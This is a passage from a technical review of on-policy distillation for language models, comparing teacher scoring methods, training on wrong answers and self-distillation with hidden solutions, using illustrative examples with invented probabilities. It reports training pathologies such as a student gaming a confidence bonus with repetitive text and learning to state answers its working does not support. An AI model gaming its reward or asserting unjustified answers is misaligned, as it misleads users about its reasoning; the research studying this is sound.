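In most of the other attempts, the student writes "so it cost 48" and gets a penalty of −1.10. The update moves most of the lost probability to "the discount was", which the student was already four times as likely to write as "wait". The uncertain teacher would have caused almost the same update, so on these attempts the student gains almost nothing from having the correcting teacher instead.

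With enough samples, the rare reward of +3.48 does affect training. Calculating reverse KL over the full vocabulary removes the need to draw that rare sample, but it doesn't change the average update. Reverse KL raises the logit of "wait", the raw value that the network converts into a probability, by 0.09 per unit of step size. Forward KL raises it by 0.63, about seven times as much, because it weights tokens by the teacher's probability instead of the student's.

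Comparing only the student's most likely tokens can remove the correction, because "wait" may not be among them. Liu and colleagues avoided this by combining the student's top ten tokens with the teacher's top ten. In their experiments, this method's average accuracy was still 1.1 to 1.7 points lower than that of sampled-token scoring.

A student can write "wait" more often without recovering more often. The student in Fu and colleagues' example wrote it repeatedly without changing course, and the models that Chen and colleagues studied often failed even after they had begun to question a mistake. To teach recovery, the teacher has to favor the right correction after "wait" as well as the word itself.

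### Rewarding the teacher's confidence

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called Lookahead Group Reward, which encourages the student to choose tokens that leave the teacher confident about what comes next. At points where the student is uncertain, the method takes its eight most likely next tokens. For each candidate $a$ after prefix $c$, it finds the highest probability the teacher would give to any token $v$ that follows:

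$$r(a) = \max_v \pi_T(v \mid c, a).$$

The method subtracts the average of the eight values from each value, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the result to the ordinary token-level score as a bonus. A candidate gets a positive bonus if it leaves the teacher more confident than the other candidates do on average.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.35% with the lookahead reward and 45.78% with ordinary OPD, a gain of 2.57 points. Its scores improved on most of the benchmarks but fell by 0.4 points on AIME 2024. The smaller student gained 1.61 points on average. A public model that other developers had trained with GRPO from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point averaged 50.22%, although it used different training data.

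The benefit depended on how long the answers could be. When training limited the smaller student to 3,000 tokens, the reward lowered its accuracy on all three AIME sets by 0.4 to 5.4 points. When the limit was 39,000 tokens, the reward raised it on all three by 2.9 to 4.9 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the reward helps most where long prefixes have weakened the teacher's ordinary scores.

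But the teacher can also be confident after a prefix that contains a mistake. In the shirt problem, suppose the teacher's highest next-token probability is 0.98 after "so it cost 48", because only a short closing phrase remains, and 0.40 after "wait", because a correction could begin in several ways. If these are the only two candidates, the bonus is +1 for the wrong conclusion and −1 for "wait". Adding this bonus to the correcting teacher's scores reduces the penalty on the wrong conclusion from −1.10 to −0.10 and the reward for "wait" from +3.48 to +2.48.

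Liu and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they multiplied the bonus by ten. The student began to write repetitive text, which made the teacher's predictions very confident. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 37.1% instead of 46.7%. The future agreement bias of the sequence-level objective has a similar cause, since that objective also favors text with predictable continuations.

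At its normal weight, the reward raised average accuracy, so the teacher's confidence was probably a useful but imperfect sign of a good prefix in these experiments. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* supports this interpretation, since it found lower teacher entropy on correct answers. The reward should steer the student away from mistakes that make the teacher uncertain, but it encourages mistakes when the teacher is confident in them.

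## What happens when students train on their wrong answers

If teachers often miss mistakes, a student that trains mostly on its wrong answers should get worse, or at least improve less than one that trains on right answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall in one such experiment. But in several other experiments, students improved about as much from wrong answers as from right ones. The choice of teacher seems to matter more than whether the answers are correct.

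### How often teachers agree with wrong answers

Ma measured how much of a student's text the teacher agrees with, separating right answers from wrong ones. A Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters wrote 1,024 answers to math problems, and a Qwen3 teacher with 32 billion parameters scored every token. Ma converted each score $s_t$ into a measure of disagreement that is never negative:

$$d_t = e^{s_t} - 1 - s_t.$$

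This is zero if both models give the token the same probability. Ma counted a token as agreement if $d_t$ was at most 0.15, which corresponds to a score between about −0.60 and +0.50. The table shows the percentage of all tokens in each group.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models nearly agree | 24.6 | 67.8 | 92.4 |
| Models clearly differ | 1.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Total | 26.2 | 73.8 | 100 |

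Agreement-on-failure is the share of tokens that are in wrong answers and on which the student and teacher nearly agree. It was 67.84%, and 67.68% when the student and teacher were both Qwen2.5 models.

These figures follow almost entirely from the totals in the table, so they are less alarming than they look. The student answered 36% of the problems correctly, and its wrong answers were 1.6 times as long as its right ones, so 73.8% of all tokens were in wrong answers. The models agreed on 92.4% of tokens. If agreement had nothing to do with correctness, agreement-on-failure would be 0.738 × 0.924 = 68.2%. The same calculation works for Ma's other tests.

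| Test | Tokens in wrong answers | Tokens with agreement | Expected if unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 73.8% | 92.4% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72.1% | 94.4% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3, problems the teacher always solves | 15.9% | 94.2% | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The measured value is slightly below the expected one each time, so there is no sign that teachers favor wrong answers. The figures show that agreement is almost unrelated to whether an answer is right. This isn't surprising, because most tokens in any answer are easy to predict, and two models from the same family usually predict them alike.

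Agreement-on-failure can also be high when the teacher catches every mistake. In the main test, the models clearly differed on 8.1% of tokens in wrong answers, or about 100 tokens in an answer of average length. The mistake could be one of those tokens. In the ice-cube example, Ma's measure would count the unpenalized final answer as agreement-on-failure even though the teacher had already caught the error.

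The threshold can also hide disagreement. If a student gives a token 90% probability and the teacher gives it 50%, the score is −0.59, which Ma's measure counts as agreement. Yet the teacher might have an even chance of correcting a mistake at that token.

The last row of the table is the most informative about undetected mistakes. In the main test, the teacher got only 38% of its attempts right, hardly better than the student. Ma therefore repeated the measurement on 1,033 problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. On these, the student got 86.9% of its answers right, and agreement-on-failure fell to 14.76%, mainly because there were fewer wrong answers. But the models still differed on only 7.3% of tokens in wrong answers, compared with 5.5% in right ones. So even a teacher that reliably solves a problem may disagree with a wrong answer only slightly more often than with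 a right one.

### Why the final answer doesn't locate the mistake

An obvious remedy is to combine the teacher's scores with a check of the final answer. Ma argues that this is not enough to find the mistake within a wrong answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and consider any rule that sets a token's weight in training from these two facts alone:

$$w_t = f(d_t, z).$$

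Two tokens with the same disagreement in the same answer always get the same weight. In the shirt problem, suppose the teacher gives a score of −0.04 to both the student's sound opening phrase and the mistaken "20% of 40" that comes later. Both phrases have the same $d_t$ and belong to the same wrong answer, so any choice of $f$ that penalizes the mistake penalizes the sound phrase equally.

This limitation applies to any single answer but is weaker across many. The sound phrase also appears in right answers, where a rule that rewards success raises its probability. The mistake appears mostly in wrong ones, so its penalties accumulate. Reinforcement learning relies on this effect. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update of one GRPO variant favors each token in proportion to how much it improves the student's chance of success.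 But the effect requires many answers to the same problem, including some right ones.

Disagreement may be an even poorer guide to whether a flawed prefix is worth continuing. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement scored 0.392 at separating prefixes the teacher could still recover from and those it could not, where guessing scores 0.5. Ma suggests getting the missing information from labels for individual steps, teacher continuations of the student's prefixes, and comparisons that show where right and wrong answers to the same problem diverge.

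Ma also trained students in three ways for 150 steps, with two random seeds each. One method used all the student's answers, and another used only the correct ones. The third also used only the correct ones for distillation but added a term that made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones. The table gives averages in percent.

| Training | Final accuracy | Best accuracy during training | Agreement-on-failure |
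|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 76.2 | 78.9 | 28.3 |
| Correct answers only | 75.2 | 76.8 | 27.5 |
| Correct answers plus contrast | 77.0 | 78.2 | 33.4 |

Ma concludes that none of the methods consistently reduced agreement-on-failure. But this share is a poor measure of harm. The third method had the highest share and also the highest final accuracy, and the share can rise just because wrong answers get longer.

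The accuracy figures are more useful. Accuracy was about a point lower when wrong answers were left out, though it should have risen if they were teaching the student to make errors. This is only weak evidence, since the difference is small for two seeds and removing wrong answers also reduces the amount of training text.

### A decline on hard problems

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the worry more directly by concentrating training on problems the student found hard. The student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the main teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The student already solved 89.6% of a sample of 800 problems, so the researchers searched 8,000 candidates for those it solved at most 75% of the time. They found 1,034 and trained the student on 904 of them.

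They describe these as problems the student "currently fails", but the student could sometimes solve many of them. It never solved 57 of the 800 problems in the sample. At that rate, problems it never solved would make up only a little over half of the hard set.

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent. A soft prefix is a set of trained vectors placed before the prompt while the model stays unchanged. The last three rows are runs of the same configuration with different random seeds.

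| Method | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prefix, self-distillation | 26.7 | 13.3 | −13.3 |
| Soft prefix, OPD | 26.7 | 20.0 | −6.7 |
| Whole model, forward KL | 40.0 | 30.0 | −10.0 |
| Whole model, reverse KL | 46.7 | 36.7 | −10.0 |
| Standard library, reverse KL, seed 42 | 46.7 | 40.0 | −6.7 |
| Standard library, reverse KL, seed 0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | −20.0 |
| Standard library, reverse KL, seed 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

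Three further configurations from a separate codebase also lost accuracy, so accuracy fell in all eight. If each result were as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078. The KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher cannot correct a mistake already in the prefix and may reinforce it instead.

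The size of the decline is very uncertain. The test has only thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations. The run with seed 42 counts as a loss of 6.7 points, but its final score of 40.0% matches the untrained student's score in two of those evaluations. Of the seven runs in the table, only the one that lost 20 points shows a statistically significant change on its own. When the researchers retested two of the fully trained models on AIME 2025, each solved one more problem than the untrained student.

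The agreement between the eight configurations is less convincing than the sign test suggests. They all use the same thirty problems, so a few unlucky questions could affect several results at once. One configuration rewarded correct answers without using a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions, so neither tested distillation from a teacher's scores. If the run without a teacher also lost accuracy, something else in the setup may have been harmful. Excluding those two and the self-distillation run leaves five configurations, all of which declined, and a sign test on those five gives p = 0.06.

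The researchers also excluded a ninth configuration, in which OPD followed the imitation of reference solutions. Imitation had lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and OPD restored it to the untrained student's level. They reasonably interpreted this as repairing the damage from imitation rather than adding a new ability. If this configuration were counted as an improvement, eight declines out of nine would have a probability of 0.04.

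As a control, they used the same training code to distill a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 0.5-billion-parameter one on grade-school math. Accuracy on 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. They conclude that OPD works when most of the student's prefixes are correct. But this student initially failed more than half of the test problems, so it probably also trained on many wrong answers. The gain shows that the code works, but it doesn't support the claim about correct prefixes.

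We can't tell whether the wrong answers caused the decline, because there is no comparison run that trains the same student with the same teacher on problems the student can solve.

### Equal gains from failed and solved problems

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with other models. During training, the student answered each problem four times, and the researchers kept or discarded the problem depending on how many answers were right. The table shows average accuracy over six math benchmarks, in percent.

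| Problems kept for training | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4 | 52.4 |
| All four answers wrong | 41.4 | 52.1 |
| All four answers right | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| At least one answer wrong | 42.0 | 52.8 |

The student trained only on wrong answers in the second row and only on right answers in the third, yet the results are nearly identical. Training did have an effect. After training only on wrong answers, the smaller student scored 78.8% on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.7% for the same model before training, though the evaluation settings may have differed.

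Hou and colleagues also trained this model on one problem at a time. Before training, it averaged 42.4% across six math benchmarks. The table compares eight easy problems with eight hard ones. The student and teacher together had solved the hard problems less than 10% of the time.

| Training set | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| One easy problem | 48.0–49.3% |
| One hard problem | 50.2–51.7% |
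| About 17,000 problems | 53.7% |

The student's accuracy stayed at 0% on the hard problems it trained on, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising. GRPO would provide no training signal on problems the student never solves.

The hard problems helped more because the student wrote longer answers to them. With answers of up to 7,168 tokens, training on one of the hard problems beat training on an easy one by 3.9 points. When the researchers cut off almost every answer at 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.5 points. So wrong answers are probably not better training material in themselves.

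In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for each student, an ordinary one and one that had received extra reinforcement learning on math. They built one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers failed in a single attempt and another set that both solved. The table shows how many points each student gained over six benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
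|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 1.5B, extra RL | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 7B, ordinary | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4B, extra RL | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 8B, ordinary | +1.2 | +0.2 |

Changing the teacher affected the result far more than changing the problems. The students' answers to the problems that both teachers failed were probably mostly wrong, although the researchers did not measure this. Each teacher also had only one attempt at each problem, so it could have solved some of the "failed" ones on another try.

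Problems the teacher failed can still be of some use in training. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) reports average accuracy of 55.0% when these problems were given full weight, 55.5% when they were removed and 56.4% when they were given reduced weight. These differences are small.

### Learning where to keep options open

A teacher that can't solve a problem can still have useful reasoning habits. Yang, Tang and colleagues divide these habits into which continuations a model is likely to produce and at which points it has more than one likely continuation. They measure the second with the entropy of the model's predictions.

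Researchers recorded the entropy of the student's and the teacher's predictions at every token of an answer and computed the correlation between the two sequences. The correlation is near 1 if the two models become more and less certain in the same places. In one example, it rose from 0.85 before training to 0.99 afterwards. In training runs that improved the student, the correlation and accuracy rose together. In runs that failed, the correlation started high and soon stopped rising.

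To test whether this pattern causes the improvement, the researchers gave one teacher the entropy of another. At each token, they divided the first teacher's logits $z_A$ by a temperature $T_t$, chosen so that its entropy matched the second teacher's:

$$H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{A,t}/T_t)\big) = H_{B,t}.$$

Changing the temperature makes a model more or less certain about the next token but doesn't change how it ranks the options. Suppose a student serves as its own teacher after the mistake in the shirt problem, and a temperature of 2 brings its entropy to the required level. Each phrase again counts as one token.

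| Next phrase | Student | Same model at temperature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so it cost 48" | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.26 |
| "the discount was" | 0.08 | 0.21 | +0.95 |
| "wait" | 0.02 | 0.10 | +1.64 |

This teacher still assigns higher probability to the wrong conclusion, but it rewards the student for writing "wait" more often, even without access to the right answer. At a correct step, the same change would lower the student's confidence, so the benefit depends on raising entropy at mistaken steps rather than correct ones.

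The DeepSeek-R1 distilled student improved by 2.2 points in 100 steps when it learned from its own predictions, adjusted to match the entropy of a teacher that had received extra reinforcement learning. It improved by 4.8 points when it learned from the teacher's actual predictions. The student would have learned nothing from its own predictions without the adjustment, so the entropy pattern alone caused the 2.2-point gain.

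The reverse test gave a successful teacher the entropy of an unsuccessful one. The students gained less but kept most of the improvement, so the teacher's preferences among continuations also matter a lot. The one-problem experiments fit this account too. Hou and colleagues found that the student moved closest to the teacher on words such as "Wait", "Alternatively", "Because" and "Since".

A student can become more reliable by learning general habits, even if training doesn't correct every specific error. *Solving Without Stopping*, a 2026 study of distillation into small models, found that most of the gain in accuracy came from problems the student could already sometimes solve, and at most an eighth came from problems it had never solved before training. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned to carry out a procedure with over 95% accuracy,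 but their accuracy stayed at or below about 30% when the answers depended on facts they did not know, even though the teacher was confident of the correct digits. A mistake caused by a missing fact may therefore persist even if the teacher flags it.

### Whether scores favor right answers

Another way to judge a teacher is to check whether it gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations*, call this informativeness. Let $\bar{s}$ be the average token-level score of an answer:

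$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}[\bar{s} \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar{s} \mid \text{wrong}].$$

In the original shirt table, the wrong answer averages −0.71 if the teacher flags the mistake and +0.04 if it does not. If right answers averaged −0.10, informativeness would be +0.61 in the first case and −0.14 in the second. A negative value means training favors the tokens of wrong answers over those of right ones.

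Wang and colleagues trained a base Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters using four teachers. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness throughout, and its student hardly improved. The informativeness of a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with similar training rose from negative to positive, and its student finished best. The two ordinary teachers had informativeness near zero throughout, and their students improved quickly before leveling off.

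This suggests that informativeness could predict how well distillation works, but other results in the same paper weaken the case. The paper reports about 2% accuracy on AIME 2025 for the strongest teacher's student, but its results table lists 13.5% for what appears to be the same pair and method. With a student that had already received further training, the strongest teacher gave the better result on three of four benchmarks. Informativeness therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher.

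A positive value isn't enough for success either. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a teacher that improved its student with one that did not. A random right answer had a 73% chance of a higher average score than a random wrong one with the successful teacher, and a 75% chance with the unsuccessful one. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found similar values of 70% and 69% for two other teachers, using differences in probability instead of log-probability.

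These results can be consistent with Ma's finding that agreement barely predicts correctness, because Ma looked at single tokens. A slight tendency to disagree more in wrong answers can become noticeable when averaged over a thousand tokens. The average can then help identify which answers are wrong without locating the mistake. Hard problems could also produce both more wrong answers and more disagreement, so a fair test should compare answers to the same problem.

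Armandpour and colleagues tested whether the teacher's feedback at individual tokens moves the student in the right direction. They sampled many continuations from each point in an answer to estimate how often each next token led to success. From these estimates they calculated the ideal change in the student's probabilities. They then compared its direction with that of the change the feedback would cause, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

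| Student and task | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, reading comprehension | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reading comprehension | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, general knowledge | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, general knowledge | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The feedback pointed toward success more often in wrong answers than in right ones, though the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. If teachers usually encouraged mistakes, we would expect the opposite. But all the values are close to zero. With only two possible tokens at each point, an average of 0.058 would mean that the feedback was right 52.9% of the time. The averages also combine results from larger teachers and from versions of the student that had extra information in their prompts. Feedback on wrong answers seems slightly helpful on average, but teachers could still miss or encourage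 many individual mistakes.

### What could explain the different results

Selecting problems by the student's failures instead of the teacher's does not seem to explain the decline that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found. Li, Kong and colleagues selected problems more strictly, keeping only those on which all four answers were wrong, and saw no harm.

The teacher is a more likely explanation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested almost the same pair on a general set of math problems, with the models' thinking mode turned off, and the student gained only 0.5 points. It gained 15.3 points when the teacher was a version of the 4-billion-parameter model that had received extra reinforcement learning. So the teacher in the experiment on hard problems may have been little help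 on any problems.

A poorly chosen teacher can also lower accuracy even when the training problems aren't selected for difficulty. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a student that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model into it. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning. Its habits apparently moved back toward those of models that hadn't had that training. Something similar could happen to any capable student that moves closer to its teacher.

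The student's strength could matter for the same reason. A student that already solves 89.6% of similar problems has little room to improve, and training may weaken what it already does well. The smaller student that improved in the control experiment had much more room to improve.

Training settings are another possible cause. In the standard-library runs, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than Yang, Tang and colleagues did, and 4 answers per update instead of 64. Such updates are noisier and can do more damage. But the successful control used an even higher learning rate and 8 answers per update, so these settings do not always cause a decline.

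Training on problems the teacher cannot solve can still improve a student's accuracy on other problems, perhaps because the teacher improves the student's general habits even when it does little to correct specific errors. In token-replacement experiments by Li, Hou and colleagues, the teacher's tokens raised accuracy from 6.5% to 66.6% on problems that only the teacher could solve, but only from 3.4% to 10.2% on problems that neither could solve.

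This also means overall accuracy could hide some harm. Better habits might raise a student's average by several points while a few undetected mistakes become more frequent. None of these experiments measured how often a particular mistake occurred before and after training, so they do not rule this out.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test could use one student and two teachers, the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version of it with extra reinforcement learning. Each teacher would train one copy of the student on problems the student always solves and another on problems the student always fails. The test could define failure as *Projected Distillation* (2026) does, keeping a problem only if all 16 of the untrained student's answers are wrong. Separate runs should cover failed problems that the teacher can solve and failed problems that it cannot.

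Answers would need to be of similar length in all the runs, because longer answers can make hard problems look more useful than they are. The training settings should be identical, with several random seeds and at least a thousand test problems. The researchers would also need to measure the rate of known mistakes separately from the rate of recovery.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers reinforce errors | Failed problems give worse results with both teachers, and known mistakes become more frequent |
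| The teacher determines the outcome | The teacher with extra reinforcement learning helps on both kinds of problem, and the ordinary one on neither |
| Students learn general habits | Recovery improves even on problems the teacher cannot solve, while the rate of specific mistakes changes little |
| Strong students have little to gain | A weaker student improves with the same teacher and training settings |

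More than one of these explanations could be true. If students recovered from mistakes better but also made specific mistakes more often, the net effect would depend on the test problems. Another run that left out the text after each first mistake could then show whether that text caused the harm.

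## When the teacher is the same model shown the solution

An ordinary teacher may share the student's mistake, or become uncertain once the mistake is in the prefix. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) tries to avoid both problems by putting a solution in the teacher's prompt. A token's score then depends on how much the extra text changes the model's prediction. If $x$ is the question, $h$ the hidden text and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far, the score is

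$$s_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{p(h \mid x, y_{\le t})}{p(h \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The second form comes from Bayes' rule, as Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. It is only approximate for real networks, whose predictions don't perfectly follow the rules of probability. But it shows that a token scores well if it makes the hidden solution more probable. A mistake usually makes the correct solution less probable, so it should get a penalty. A valid method that differs from the hidden one may get a penalty too, and a jump to the right answer scores well even if nothing in the student's text justifies it.

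### What the teacher sees

Three papers from January 2026 introduced the main versions. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) named OPSD, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDFT. In all three, the student sees only the question.

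| Method | Hidden text in the teacher's prompt | Divergence used in practice | Teacher's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | a verified solution | forward KL, capped for each vocabulary entry | frozen at the start |
| SDPO | a successful attempt by the student, or feedback such as an error message | Jensen–Shannon | follow the student slowly or stay near the initial model |
| SDFT | an expert's demonstration | forward KL | moving average of the student's |

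The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with a blend of the two. The derivations of SDPO and SDFT both start from reverse KL, but their developers found that other divergences worked better or made training more stable. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, forward KL raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 41.1%, while reverse KL lowered it to 35.0%. They also capped the loss because words that only affect style had much larger divergences than mathematical ones and would otherwise have dominated training.

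The hidden text can make the teacher far more capable. On a tool-use benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the right tool call 42% of the time on its own and 100% with a demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them, so it was not just copying the answer. Students can also benefit. On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%.

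### One mistake caught, another covered up

Hübotter and colleagues give an example in which the teacher finds the problem. They asked a Qwen3 model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model scored most of the code's tokens near zero and disagreed at the few where a change would remove n from the range. The code satisfies the question as worded, so a teacher without the feedback would have had little basis for penalizing it.

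The shirt problem shows how the same method can go wrong. The student has again written the mistaken step "20% of 40 is 8", but the teacher's prompt now contains the correct solution, 40 ÷ 0.80 = 50. The probabilities are again invented, and each phrase is treated as one token.

| Next phrase | Student | Teacher with the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so it cost 48" | 0.90 | 0.15 | −1.79 |
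| "wait" | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.47 |
| "so it cost 50" | 0.02 | 0.80 | +3.69 |

The teacher penalizes both the wrong conclusion and the start of a correction. It rewards only a number that doesn't follow from the text but would pass a check of the final answer. On a new problem, the student will have no hidden solution to take the number from, but it can carry over the habit of stating an answer that its working doesn't support.

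### How well the teacher finds mistakes

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether a teacher that knows the solution can recover from a flawed prefix. Two other models marked the first error in answers by Qwen3 students. The researchers took 50 answers for each model size, cut them just after the error, and had the teacher write four endings to each. An ending counted as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution. The table shows the recovery rate in percent.

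| Model | Question only | Solution to another problem | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 48.5 | 41.5 | 74.5 |
| 4B | 66.0 | 51.0 | 88.5 |
| 8B | 63.0 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

The solution clearly helps, and these recoveries are not unjustified jumps like the one in the shirt problem. But the teacher can recover from an error without noticing it, by solving the problem again using the solution in its prompt. When Qiu and Agarwal had the same teachers judge whether a prefix was correct so far, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of flawed prefixes. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some of the failures, but not most, were responses that the software could not read and that were counted as wrong.

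A teacher might still penalize an error it fails to report in words, so the token-level scores matter more. Qiu and Agarwal went back to points just before an error and had the student write four alternative continuations of 128 tokens. They compared two ways of selecting one, by the student's own probability and by the average token-level score, and measured how often each led to a correct answer.

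| Model | Chosen by the student's probability | Chosen by the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| 4B | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 8B | 80.5% | 79.3% |

Only the smallest model showed a reliable improvement. This tests almost directly whether the scores steer a student away from an early mistake, although averaging over 128 tokens could hide a sharp penalty on a single token. In a separate comparison of whole answers, the teacher usually diverged from the student about as much on right answers as on wrong ones.

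The results for code are similar. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined the token where teacher and student disagreed most. In 45% to 71% of cases, that token was in text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments and documentation. The researchers' evaluation judged the token to be the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases. The real cause may still have received a smaller penalty.

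A comment can also influence the code that follows it. When the student's token at the point of greatest disagreement was replaced with the teacher's preferred one, the student went on to write a correct program in 9.9% of cases. When the teacher wrote the rest itself, it succeeded in 13.3%. Some of these successes may come from trying again, since the students that Li, Hou and colleagues tested on mathematics also succeeded about 10% of the time when they simply resumed failed answers. Still, the teacher's feedback could help by changing what the student writes next, even if it doesn't mark the error.

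*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) gives a more favorable example. Its teacher is a model trained to revise its own attempts, and the teacher's prompt contains the student's answer and whether it was right. In the wrong answer the paper shows, the strongest penalties fell on tokens related to the mistake. Training a model to revise may make it better at locating mistakes, but one example doesn't show how often it succeeds.

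### Shortcuts and references to hidden text

A teacher that is better at solving a problem may be worse at teaching it. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model three kinds of help with 725 competition problems and then used it as a teacher. The table's second column shows how often the teacher solved a problem at least once in eight attempts. The third shows the trained student's accuracy on AIME 2025 without help.

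| Hidden text | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (untrained) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Solution plan | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

The declines are about one to three problems out of thirty. In the paper's main comparison, which also used full solutions, the student finished at its starting accuracy on AIME 2025. So these results show that a better solver isn't necessarily a better teacher, but they are weak evidence that such a teacher makes the student worse.

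To interpret the teacher's scores, Du and colleagues looked at tokens scored above +2 or below −2. They kept the student's token and had the teacher continue from it for up to 16 tokens. The hidden text in this test was a graph of the solution's steps. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the hidden text and 64 recognizable signs of a correction. The researchers conclude that the teacher introduces shortcuts more than it corrects errors.

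The ratio probably overstates the problem, because a phrase in the graph such as "This matches the reasoning" may accompany a sound step, and a teacher can correct a mistake without a telltale phrase. The test also covered only the largest disagreements. But tokens with scores beyond ±1 made up 3.08% of the text and accounted for 51.78% of the total disagreement, so a few such tokens can have a large effect on training.

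Students pick up some of this language. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely solved this. In a more harmful case, a student trained by Yang, Qin and colleagues calculated an answer, wrote that the reference solution "contradicts my calculation", and started to reconsider, even though its prompt contained no reference solution.

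Such references became more common throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell. Yang, Qin and colleagues explain this by splitting the forward-KL loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; H \mid X, Y_{<t}).$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ measures how far the student is from the teacher's average prediction over all the solutions the teacher might see. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the teacher's next token depends on which solution it sees. Suppose a problem has two equally common solutions. The teacher gives the first step of whichever one is in its prompt a probability of 0.9 and the other step 0.1. The student can't see the solution, so its best choice is 0.5 for each, which leaves a forward KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Training can't remove this gap if the student treats the two cases alike.

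The average update is still sound because the pulls toward the two solutions cancel out. But each actual update uses only one solution, and Yang, Qin and colleagues argue that these pulls build up until the student learns spurious links between questions and solutions. The formula alone doesn't prove this. It also treats the solution as random, whereas a training question often comes with one fixed solution. A large enough student could memorize that solution, which would reduce the loss on the training questions but wouldn't help with new ones.

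The early peak may also be partly due to the learning rate, which was ten times higher for OPSD than for GRPO. The OPSD student still averaged 52.5% over five benchmarks, slightly above the 51.5% it started with, while GRPO reached 53.9%. As a remedy, *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses a check of the final answer to determine whether each token's probability rises or falls.

### Fewer second thoughts

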